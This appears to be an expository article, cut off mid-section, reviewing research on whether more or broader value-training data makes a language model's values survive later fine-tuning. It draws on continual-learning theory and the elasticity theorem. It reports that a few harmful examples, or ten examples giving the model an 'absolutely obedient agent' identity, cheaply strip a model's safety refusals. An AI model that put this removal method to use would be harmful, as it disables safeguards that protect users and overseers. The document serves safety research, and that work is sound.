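# Whether more and broader value training data makes a language model's values harder to fine-tune away

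## How a trained value can be lost in later training

Developers train large language models in several rounds, and in some of these they try to give the model values, such as honesty or concern for animals. For most models, more training follows. The developer goes on to train the model for coding or mathematics, and a business that adopts it may train it again on customer-service transcripts. Every round adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so a later round can unintentionally undo part of an earlier one. A value's durability is how much of it remains after a stated kind and amount of later training. It is an open question whether developers can make a value durable from the start by training it with more data or more varied data.

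Researchers have had clear evidence since 2023 that later training can weaken a model's trained values. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) further trained two chat models that had already had extensive safety training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They used a single pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Before and after this training, they tested the models on 330 harmful requests, thirty in each of eleven categories such as malware and fraud, and had GPT-4 grade each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of answers graded 5, the most harmful, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

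Those models are obsolete, but the effect still appears in recent work. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions. The model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 5.8% to 33.5%, averaged over the six possible task orders.

### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its weights shift to predict each next token a little better. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its whole training recipe, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining.

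Midtraining comes next. The term has no standard meaning, but a workable definition, from Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, is an intermediate phase that uses more specialised data than pretraining, still mixed with general text. It is typically shorter than pretraining but longer than the fine-tuning that follows. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens and concentrated on code, mathematics and general knowledge. Developers can also use this stage to train values. In synthetic document training, they have a model write large numbers of articles, stories and reports that describe a principle or show someone following it, and add these to the training data. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used this technique with an invented code of conduct, pairing their documents one to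 one with ordinary pretraining text.

Supervised fine-tuning then turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to assign a higher probability to each response given its instruction.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that raters preferred and one that they rejected, to make the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred one. Some methods first train a separate reward model to score answers, while others, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model directly on the pairs.

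In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. A program can often score answers to mathematics and coding problems. Preference training with a reward model is also a form of reinforcement learning.

"Fine-tuning" on its own means any shorter round of training after the main training. Much of it uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

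Value training data is any text, conversation or reward meant to give a model a value rather than a skill or a fact. It can enter at any of these stages, though a stage called "alignment" may contain less of it than the name suggests. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on topics such as immigration and abortion during supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Supervised fine-tuning largely set those positions, often very early in the run. Standard preference training rarely moved them, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets express nearly the same values and so give the model little signal about which values to prefer.

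### What counts as a value

For the question of durability, a value is a stable pattern of choices across situations. An honest model tells a buyer that the kettle is cracked, tells a manager that the sales figures do not add up, and reports that its own code failed a test. Any one of these alone would be weak evidence of honesty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "disposition" to mean much the same thing, a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways. Bhatia and colleagues measure a value as the model's average stance (support, neutral or oppose) over many questions on one topic. This measure is usable, but it captures opinions given in a chat, such as a stance on immigration, rather than choices with something at stake.

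The principles a language model states can differ widely from the ones it acts on. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models, comparing the principles a model gives in answer to a general question with its decisions in concrete cases. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models of the time a standard psychological questionnaire about values, then had them choose among courses of action in 3,000 real situations drawn from Reddit posts. The correlation between the models' questionnaire answers and their choices was only 0.32. It was 0.41 for the human participants, so the gap is not unique to models. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), models' responses matched their stated values slightly less closely with step-by-step reasoning than without it.

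Refusing harmful requests is also not the same as having a value, and refusals can fall while a model's other tendencies stay the same. This complicates the evidence on durability, much of which measures refusals because test sets of harmful requests are easy to find and score. Kaplan fine-tuned two models on correct medical advice. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, and by 31 in Qwen3.5-9B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Neither model became detectably more self-interested, which Kaplan tested by asking whether it would take resources or autonomy beyond what its task needed. After training on subtly harmful answers to the same medical questions, the models did become more self-interested, giving the acceptable answer 31 points less often (Llama) and 43 points less often (Qwen) than after training on the correct advice. The contrast is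 large, although the refusal figures come from only 35 requests and a comparison that Kaplan had not planned, and the self-interest test on Llama could easily have missed a shift of less than about 11 points.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results support the same conclusion. Before fine-tuning, their Llama model refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. Afterwards it refused 12.3%. The training that made the model more willing to help with harmful requests also made it more willing to answer these harmless ones, so at least part of the change looks like a general drop in its tendency to refuse. A study of refusals therefore provides only indirect evidence about honesty or concern for animals. It shows that later training can weaken a tendency that earlier training instilled, but leaves open whether a broader value would weaken in the same way.

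### Unrelated, conflicting and hostile training

Later training means any training after the stage in which the model acquired the value. Results from one kind of later training do not necessarily hold for another.

Unrelated fine-tuning uses data that neither teaches the value nor contradicts it. Code is a clear example, because code-completion exercises don't encourage helping with cybercrime. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained models only on code, in three successive batches, compliance with harmful requests still rose by 17.5 points in Mistral-7B and 22.9 points in Llama-3-8B. The likely cause is interference, in which weight changes that serve later learning damage earlier learning. Researchers call its severe form catastrophic forgetting. Alpaca is a slightly less clear case than code. Qi and colleagues suggested forgetting as one explanation of their result and a tension between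 helpfulness and harmlessness as another, since many examples of an assistant following instructions may slightly weaken its tendency to refuse.

Conflicting fine-tuning includes at least some examples that reward or show behaviour against the value, so the model can lose the value by learning exactly what the data teach. In Baines and colleagues' main experiment, a model assigns ships to trade routes and can either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. The team midtrained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the same ship was the right choice under the charter and the most profitable. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit. The model now followed the charter 13% of the time,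 though in ordinary chat it still endorsed the charter at about the same rate as before. Both runs used the same value training data and the same number of fine-tuning examples, so a developer who had seen only the first would have badly overestimated how durable the value was.

In hostile training, someone chooses the data to remove the value and can keep trying until something works. A value's survival through a few thousand coding exercises is therefore very little evidence that it would survive hostile training. Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8% with only ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. A hundred examples raised it to 91.8%. They also wrote ten examples with no harmful content that taught the model a new identity as an "absolutely obedient agent", and these worked nearly as well.

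A remedy that works well against harmful fine-tuning data can also help less when the data is harmless. Qi and colleagues tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into the fine-tuning data. Adding 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones lowered the harmful-answer rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. With Alpaca, whose data is unrelated to safety, adding 250 safe examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. The comparison is rough, since the safe examples were half of the data in the first case and a small fraction in the second. But someone who had tested the remedy only on harmful data would have expected it to help a good deal more in everyday use. Most businesses that fine-tune a model presumably don't object to its values, so their main concern should be the effect of unrelated data.

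### Volume and spread

"More value training data" can mean greater volume, measured in tokens or examples, or greater spread, meaning a wider variety of topics, situations, formats and wording.

Suppose a developer wants an honest model and writes a dilemma in which a shop's chatbot knows that a kettle is faulty and a customer asks whether it is a good buy. The developer could have another model reword this dilemma 10,000 times, or could collect 10,000 different dilemmas about subjects such as tax returns, failed experiments and friends' bad poems. If the texts are of similar length, the two datasets have about the same volume. The first varies only in wording, so a model could fit it perfectly by learning a rule that applies only to faulty kettles. That rule would fail on most of the second dataset, where the cases have only honesty in common.

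Kaplan's test applies the same reasoning to measurement. It uses six wordings of each of thirty questions about self-interest, for a total of 180 prompts. Because answers to rewordings of one question tend to agree, the error estimates treat the prompts as thirty independent pieces of evidence. Whether training data behave the same way would have to be tested. Rewordings may well help a model learn something more firmly, even if they do not broaden what it learns.

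Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and with every dataset. They suspected that the original safety data might have covered those subjects less well, but thought an imbalance in the pretraining text could equally be responsible.

Larger datasets are usually more varied too, because someone who writes ten times as many documents will run into new situations. An experiment that compares a small, narrow dataset with a large, varied one therefore cannot show whether size or variety caused the result.

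The volume of value training data can mean the number of unique tokens, the number of tokens trained on including repeats, or the share of all the model's training. Ten passes over 30 million unique tokens of text about honesty make 300 million tokens of training, but the last nine passes add no new text. The share depends on how much other training the model gets. The 190 million tokens that Baines and colleagues used would be about 0.2% of Olmo 3's midtraining and 0.003% of its pretraining.

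A claim about "more data" may be true on only some of these counts, so good experiments test them separately. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) used datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens about music, not values. In one set of runs, they repeated the data for as long as the model kept improving on held-out text. In another, they showed the model the data exactly once and varied only how much of it came in pretraining rather than afterwards. Only the second design can separate the effect of seeing data earlier from the effect of seeing more of it.

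This research contains four competing views of what makes a value last. The first is that more training data protects a value. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model under further training keeps what it learned from larger datasets and loses what it learned from smaller ones. The second is that more varied data protects a value. The theory and experiments in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) suggest that less varied fine-tuning data narrow the range of a model's answers and make it spring back more strongly under further training. The third is that the timing of the data matters more than the amount. Feng and colleagues mixed some of the later data into pretraining and found that the models retained more of it, even when they had looked no better beforehand. The fourth is that earlier value training matters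 little once the next dataset favours something else, as happened when Baines and colleagues changed 164 examples.

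## What continual learning theory predicts

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to train one model on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. Training a model on a value and then on other data fits that description, with the value as the earlier task, so the theory gives predictions about when more or broader value training data should help. Much of the theory comes from small networks and linear models, where the mechanisms are easy to follow, but only experiments can show how strong each mechanism is in a large language model.

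### Interference

In the classic demonstration of catastrophic forgetting, from 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 sums that add one to a digit, such as 3+1 and 1+3, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the sums that add two. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, the network's score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within the first five trials on the new ones, and to 1% within another five. After 15 trials it got none right. In an earlier experiment, people who learned one list of word pairs and then a second list that reused one word from each pair forgot the first list only gradually.

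The new sums did not contradict the old ones. The damage arose because both sets depended on the same weights. Training measures the model's error on some examples (the loss) and computes the gradient, the direction in which a change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a small step the opposite way, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Let A be the task that the model learned earlier and B the task it is learning now, with gradients g_A and g_B. A single step for B changes the loss on A by about

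−η (g_A · g_B)

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product g_A · g_B is positive, and the step for B also improves A. When they are perpendicular, the dot product is zero and A does not change. When they point in opposing directions, it is negative and A gets worse.

Once the model has learned A completely, g_A is zero, so the formula gives no damage from the first step. But that step moves the weights away from the minimum of the loss on A, so g_A is no longer zero. If training on B keeps moving the weights in the same direction, the dot product becomes negative, and the early damage grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. A hundred steps of fine-tuning could therefore look harmless even if a thousand steps on the same data would do harm.

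### A value in a linear model

Suppose each situation is a list of numbers, treated as an arrow of length 1. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, and the sum represents how strongly the value shapes the response. The cosine of the angle between two situations measures their similarity, from 1 for identical situations to 0 for unrelated ones, whose arrows are perpendicular.

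The developer trains the value on one input, a, with a target output of 1. Starting from zero, the weights end up equal to a. Later training uses another input, b, with a target of 0, because a coding exercise, say, gives the model no occasion to act on the value. Gradient descent fits b by moving the weights the shortest distance that will do it, a property of linear models on which Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, build their analysis. Here, that means removing the part of the weights that lies along b. The output on a is now

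1 − (cosine of the angle between a and b)²

With a cosine of 0.1, the value output is still 0.99. At 0.5 it is 0.75, and at 0.9 only 0.19.

One slightly similar input is therefore almost harmless, but fine-tuning datasets contain thousands. Fifty mutually perpendicular inputs, each with a cosine of 0.1 to a, would together halve the value output, and a hundred would reduce it to zero. Even unrelated data can interfere, because inputs to a chat model are more alike than random directions, which are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. For example, a coding exercise and a request for malware both arrive as an instruction from a user to an assistant, so training on one can affect the response to the other.

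More copies of a would not have helped. Once the output on a is 1, the error and gradient are both zero, so further copies don't change the weights. Close rewordings of a would add very little, since they point in almost the same direction as a.

Unlike in this example, a language model's usual loss never quite reaches zero, so repeating a training example keeps making the model more confident of it. If repetition took the weights from a to three times a, training on a later input with a cosine of 0.9 would leave an output of 0.57 rather than 0.19, which might be enough to preserve the model's behaviour. But each repetition moves the weights less than the one before. In simple models, confidence grows with the logarithm of the number of passes, so going from 1,000 passes to 10,000 adds only about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

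Now suppose the developer trains the value on ten mutually perpendicular inputs, such as a faulty kettle, a tax return and a failed experiment, all with a target of 1. If a later task uses the same input as one of them, the output on that input falls to 0 and the other nine stay at 1. The model loses a tenth of the value, whereas it would have lost all of it if the developer had trained the value on that input alone.

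Wider coverage also makes a later task more likely to affect some part of the value. If there are 1,000 perpendicular directions and the later task falls on one of them at random, a value trained on one input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disappearing, while a value trained on ten inputs has a 1 in 100 chance of losing a tenth. The average loss is the same in this model, but wider coverage replaces a small risk of losing the whole value with a larger risk of losing a little of it.

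A single later input can still erase all ten outputs. The weights that produce them are the sum of the ten inputs, and a later input that points along this sum has a cosine of only 0.32 with each of them. Training that input to 0 reduces all ten outputs to 0. With a single value input, training a later input with the same cosine to 0 would have reduced the output by only a tenth. In a real language model, the shared direction might correspond to a habit that runs through many value examples, such as a willingness to disappoint the user. Later training that weakened this habit would weaken the value everywhere at once.

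In these examples, the target for b stays at 0 even when b is very close to a, so more similarity always means more damage. Evron and colleagues studied a milder case, in which one set of weights of limited size fits both tasks. Two nearly identical tasks must then have nearly the same right answers, so training on one helps with the other. After the model has trained once on each task, forgetting is zero if the angle between them is 0 or 90 degrees, and can be greatest at 45 degrees. On this account, the later data most likely to weaken a value are similar enough to the situations where it applies to use the same weights, but different enough to need other answers. Sales transcripts may fit that description better than code does when the value is honesty.

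Researchers have also constructed a long series of tasks, each very similar to the one before, that makes a model forget almost everything it learned earlier. A developer who checks only that each round of fine-tuning changed the model little could miss this kind of drift.

### Overlap in neural networks

Interference in a neural network depends on the similarity between its internal representations, the patterns of activity that inputs produce. French argued in the 1990s that catastrophic forgetting was largely a consequence of overlap between these patterns. He reduced forgetting by training networks in which only a few units were strongly active for any one input, but this sparsity generally makes a network worse at handling new examples. The trade-off matters for values because a developer wants honesty learned from examples about kettles to carry over to questions about tax returns.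 That requires shared representations, which also expose the value to interference.

Pretraining can ease the problem. By 1993 researchers had found that catastrophic interference disappeared in networks that had first trained on random samples from a highly regular subject area. The prior training helped by making the later material familiar. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a workshop summary, describes a version in which the networks first trained on many items of the same type as the new ones. For a language model, this suggests that broad pretraining on code might protect a value from fine-tuning on code, because a model that already writes good code needs smaller changes.

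*Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) extended the idea to much larger models. Large pretrained models forgot far less than models trained from scratch, and they forgot less as the model and the pretraining dataset grew. The representations of different categories also became closer to perpendicular with scale, as we would expect from the linear example.

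Scale has not solved the problem for values. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-8B both had very large pretraining runs, and both lost much of their tendency to refuse after harmless fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues cite 2025 work by Springer and others, who found that longer pretraining can make a model's abilities more brittle under later changes. Ramasesh and colleagues varied the amount of general pretraining data, so their result does not directly support the idea that more value training data makes a value more durable.

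### Rehearsal and weight consolidation

The oldest remedy for interference is rehearsal, which mixes some of the earlier examples into later training. In terms of gradients, rehearsal adds g_A back into the step. The loss on A then changes by about

−η (g_A · g_B + |g_A|²)

The added term can only lower the loss on A. It is zero while A is intact and grows as the weights drift, so rehearsal corrects damage once it begins. In the linear model with a cosine of 0.9, rehearsing a alongside b keeps the value output at 1 instead of falling to 0.19, because some set of weights produces the correct output for both.

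No set of weights can fit both a and b if they are the same input with different targets. The output is then a compromise that depends on the mix of examples. It is 0.5 with equal numbers of each and 0.9 with nine value examples for every conflicting one. The number of value examples in the later training therefore affects the compromise directly, while the data used in earlier training makes no difference to it.

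Rehearsal can reduce forgetting even when it is periodic rather than continuous. Evron and colleagues also analysed a model that alternates between two tasks, training fully on each before switching. By their formula, worst-case forgetting, measured as the average squared error over the tasks, falls from 0.125 after one cycle to less than 0.01 after ten.

A business that fine-tunes someone else's model usually lacks the original value data. In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed a substitute called pseudorehearsal, which involves feeding random inputs to the trained network, recording the outputs, and mixing these pairs into the new training data. French reports that this greatly reduced forgetting, though less than real examples did. In *Catastrophic forgetting in simple networks* (1999), Frean and Robins analysed linear networks and proved that pseudorehearsal may not work when the inputs have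 few dimensions, but that, given some fairly mild assumptions, it always works when they have many.

Another variant, A-GEM, stores old examples only to compute g_A. When g_A · g_B is negative, it removes the part of the step for B that would raise the loss on A. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, this removes the whole step, and the model cannot learn B. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) adapted A-GEM and several related methods to safety-trained language models.

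All these forms of rehearsal protect only what the chosen examples represent. A thousand stored copies of the kettle dilemma would protect honesty about kettles, but they would protect honesty about tax returns only to the extent that both depend on the same weights. A small, varied sample should therefore protect more than a large, narrow one.

Rehearsal becomes expensive when there are many earlier tasks to store and replay. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method that needs no old examples during later training. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

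(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ∗ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ∗ᵢ is its value at the end of the earlier training. Fᵢ estimates how much that weight matters to the earlier task. It is the weight's entry in the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the model's predictions change when the weight changes. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one, and Σᵢ sums the penalty over all the weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

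The method depends on the springs having different stiffnesses. In one test, a network learned a series of tasks, each of which was to recognise handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Equally stiff springs on every weight protected the first task fairly well but left the network too little freedom to learn the next. With stiffness set by F, the network learned the new tasks and kept the old ones. The method also let a single network learn several Atari games in sequence, while ordinary training never managed more than one.

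### The Bayesian reading of volume

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived their penalty from Bayes' rule, and the derivation contains perhaps the best theoretical argument that volume protects a value. It treats training as a search for the most probable weights given all the data. With value data A and later data B,

log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

log p(B | θ) is the loss on B with its sign reversed, and log p(B) does not depend on the weights. Everything the value data contributed is in p(θ | A), the probability of each possible setting of the weights after training on A. The full distribution is too complicated to compute, so the method approximates it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on θ∗ᵢ, where a narrower curve means a stiffer spring holding the weight near that value.

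Each independent example adds a term to the log probability, so n examples make the spring that holds the weights in place about n times as stiff as one example does. Suppose 1,000 value examples are fitted best by setting a single weight to 1, and 100 later examples by setting it to 0. If all examples count equally, the best setting overall is 1,000/1,100, or 0.91. With 10,000 value examples, it is 0.99. This argument applies only to unique data, since ten copies of an example provide no more evidence than one.

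Ordinary fine-tuning, however, has no such penalty. It starts from θ∗ and minimises the loss on B alone, so it uses the centre of the bell curve but ignores the width. In the one-weight example, enough fine-tuning will take the weight to 0 whether there were 1,000 value examples or 10,000. Stiffness can even become a weakness, because a given movement does the most damage in directions where the loss on the value rises steeply. Weight consolidation would hold the weights firmly in those directions, but ordinary fine-tuning does not.

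More value training data can therefore protect a value during ordinary fine-tuning only by changing where the weights end up. They might end up further from the point at which behaviour changes, as happens when the model is more confident, or in a region where the loss on the value rises slowly as the weights move. Feng and colleagues suggest a related explanation for the effect of early exposure, which is that it lets a capability form in features that later tasks don't use. Whether a larger dataset has any of these effects depends on what is in it and how the model learns it.

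Even with weight consolidation, more data doesn't automatically give more protection. In practice, researchers average F over a sample of the earlier data instead of summing it over the full set. In the image experiments of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 examples were enough for a stable estimate. An average does not grow with n, so a developer who wants ten times the data to give ten times the protection has to raise λ by hand.

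Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, identifies another flaw in the usual way of computing F, which squares the gradients of the loss on the old examples. Examples that the model already fits well have tiny gradients, so they barely contribute to F, although later training can still make the model forget them. In the extreme case of the linear model, the gradient on a is zero once the weights equal a, so this version of F is zero and the method doesn't protect the value at all. Training longer on the same value data could therefore weaken the method's protection.

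### Thin wrappers

A value may also be fragile because it occupies very little of the network. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) investigated how deeply fine-tuning changes a model. They trained small language models to count certain letters in a string, mainly *a*, and then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some runs, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

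After this fine-tuning, models that had rarely counted b in pretraining seemed to have lost the ability to count a. But when the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper, because it changes how the model uses an ability but leaves the ability largely intact.

Models that write simple children's stories showed similar effects. One was fine-tuned to avoid plot twists until only 12% of its stories had one. Thirty steps of training on stories with twists then raised the share to 56%. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% in the same number of steps.

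Jain and colleagues conclude that a business could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning it on a seemingly unrelated task. Their experiments did not test this directly, because the training that revived an old ability always required that ability. The inference is plausible for refusals, since coding exercises, for example, reward doing what the user asks, the tendency a refusal wrapper would suppress. It is less clear that honesty or concern for animals would be a wrapper at all, particularly if the model learned it from millions of tokens of varied documents.

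Their results also give some support to the older finding about familiarity. Fine-tuning did the most harm to counting *a* when counting *b* had made up only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining, and less when its share was 10% or 30%. With the larger shares, fine-tuning could build on an existing ability to count *b* and relied less on repurposing the one for *a*.

A value that has disappeared from a model's behaviour may still be present in its weights, as the ability to count a's was. Researchers test for this by measuring savings, the speed with which a network relearns something it seems to have forgotten. French describes early experiments in which networks very quickly relearned what they had apparently lost completely. Later work found that this quick relearning does not follow all catastrophic forgetting, so a low score on a value after fine-tuning could mean either that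 the value is hidden or that it has been erased.

### Predictions for volume and spread

If these mechanisms dominate, repeating value data should help little once the model has learned it. Unique data should help for as long as it brings in new situations, after which the benefit should level off. A developer could test this by creating two datasets that cover the same range of situations, one with ten times as many documents as the other. They would train a model on each until both had the same score on the value, then fine-tune both on code. If the model trained on the larger dataset still kept the value clearly better, the linear account would be missing something important. For example, more data might turn a shallow change into one that more of the network supports.

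For breadth of training data, the theory predicts the pattern of loss more than its average size. A value trained across many situations should erode unevenly, with the greatest losses in situations that resemble the fine-tuning data. A value trained in only a few situations should be closer to either fully kept or fully lost, so its durability should vary more from one fine-tuning dataset to another. Testing a broadly trained value in a single situation could therefore greatly overstate or understate how much of it remains.

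Spreading value examples across many settings should help least when later training changes something that all the examples depend on, or rewards the opposite behaviour in the situations that matter. Baines and colleagues' 164 profit-seeking examples probably rewarded the opposite behaviour in this way. They involved the same kind of shipping decision as the test, so what the model had learned about the charter in other settings could offer little protection there.

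## The view that volume protects

In a linear model, extra copies of a value example do nothing once the model has learned it. Ji and colleagues' argument from data compression gives more reason to think that volume helps. They argue that a little fine-tuning can undo alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as people intend, because alignment data is tiny beside pretraining data. Further training therefore tends to return the model to its pretraining behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. If alignment is fragile because its dataset is small, a developer might make a value durable by training the model on far more examples of it.

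### Prediction as compression

A compression program saves space by giving likely patterns short codes and unlikely ones long codes. A language model can do this too, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. With arithmetic coding, a token that the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The compressed length of a text is the total for all its tokens.

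Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise the same prediction loss, and a model that predicts a dataset better also compresses it better. Ji and colleagues therefore use compressed length to measure how well a model has kept what it learned from a dataset. If honest answers take more bits to encode after fine-tuning, the model has become less likely to give them.

They then treat a model trained on several datasets as a single code for all of them, based on the average of the datasets' probabilities, weighted by size. Suppose that 90% of replies in the value data begin by admitting a fault, compared with 10% in similar pretraining text. With a hundred pretraining tokens for every value token, the weighted average is 10.8%. The larger dataset almost entirely determines the code, so the code fits the smaller one badly.

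### The theorem

The theorem covers three datasets: the pretraining data, the value data and the new data. Let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the value data. Ji and colleagues conclude that when k is large and the new data is small compared with the value data, adding new data worsens compression of the value data about k times as fast as it worsens compression of the pretraining data.

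With 10 trillion pretraining tokens and 1 billion value tokens, k, the ratio of the two, is 10,000. If training on the new data raised the loss on pretraining text by 0.00001 bits per token, it would raise the loss on value text by about 0.1 bits per token. With 100 billion value tokens, k would be 100, and the loss on value text would rise by only 0.001 bits per token for the same rise on pretraining text.

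These figures are orders of magnitude at best, because the theorem specifies how the ratio grows with k but not the constant factor. In the proof, the constant depends on α, which describes how unevenly the data spread probability over possible responses. If α were 10, the ratio of 10,000 would fall to about 100.

Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. A pull on the pair puts the same force on both springs, and the weaker one stretches further. In their version of the spring law,

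F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔD_KL

|Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i and corresponds to a spring's stiffness. ΔD_KL corresponds to the stretch. It is the change in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from those in the dataset. The product is the same for both datasets, so the smaller one must have the larger change.

This argument is appealing because it explains a good deal with one quantity. It would explain why fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals but leave its grammar intact, and it applies to any new data, whether or not someone chose the data to do harm.

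### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues call a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour "resistance". To test for it, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on each of three datasets: Alpaca, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and safe answers to risky questions from BeaverTails. They saved a copy of the model after each third of the data, then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and vice versa.

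Going backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The widest gap was 0.2268 against 0.3229, and the narrowest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. But training loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, and the later copies had already passed through the earlier state. Either factor could make going backwards easier without any pull from pretraining. The test also kept dataset sizes fixed, so it offers no direct evidence about volume.

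"Rebound" means that a model with more alignment training returns faster towards its pretrained state when someone trains it the other way. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails. Models with more positive or safe training started with better scores but fell faster over the first few opposing examples, before the decline levelled off. The team attributes the levelling off to resistance to further change once a model is close to its pretrained state.

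Larger models rebounded more. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the early fall became steeper and the later fall gentler as size increased. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters also showed elasticity on the film reviews. The pattern also appeared when the team used direct preference optimisation for the second stage. It appeared again when they trained models on the negative reviews first and the positive ones second, so elasticity does not work only against good behaviour.

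The most relevant result for volume comes from TinyLlama, a small model with published copies from several points in pretraining. Copies with more pretraining rebounded more strongly, both among those trained on 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion tokens and among those trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion. The alignment datasets were the same sizes throughout, so k rose with pretraining, and the models lost the new behaviour faster, which is consistent with the theorem.

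### Problems with the theorem

The theorem describes a model that fits the pretraining data, the value data and the new data together. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new data, so the theorem has the same weakness as the Bayesian argument for volume. A joint fit also doesn't depend on the order of the data, so the theorem's prediction would be the same whether the developer trained the value first, last or throughout.

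Even for a joint fit, going from 1 billion to 100 billion value tokens would leave the value data deteriorating at roughly the same rate. By the formulas at the end of the proof, the effect of each new token on the value data depends mainly on the size of the *pretraining* data. The ratio falls from 10,000 to 100 because the pretraining data now deteriorates about a hundred times as fast. The spring analogy can mislead here, because a stiffer spring stretches less under the same force, but in this case the force grows along with the stiffness. The theorem therefore gives a reason to think that a large dataset fares better than a small one beside it, but not that enlarging a small dataset helps it fare better.

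The proof also has a sign problem. Ji and colleagues define their normalised compression rate as a constant minus the compressed length per token, so a higher rate should mean better compression, but they treat a higher rate as worse. Under their definition, the theorem's two positive rates would mean that new data *improves* the fit to both older datasets. The intended reading may still be right, but the proof does not establish it, so the case for elasticity has to rest on the experiments.

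The proof also assumes that the datasets have separate, independent distributions and that probability is spread over responses in the same heavy-tailed pattern. Ji and colleagues name the choice of pattern as their main theoretical limitation, but the independence assumption seems the bigger problem for values. The web is full of people being honest and people lying, so pretraining already contains text for and against the value. A value with a lot of support in pretraining has a larger effective dataset than the one the developer wrote.

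The proof also leaves out context. A real model can learn to admit faults as an assistant and to hide them when continuing a sales brochure. The two datasets then need not push the same probabilities in opposite directions, which they did in the example that ended at 10.8%.

### Does more alignment make a model less safe?

Rebound seems to be evidence against the view that volume protects, since the models with the most safety training lost their safety fastest. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to a restoring force that, like a spring's, grows as deeper alignment takes a model further from its pretrained state.

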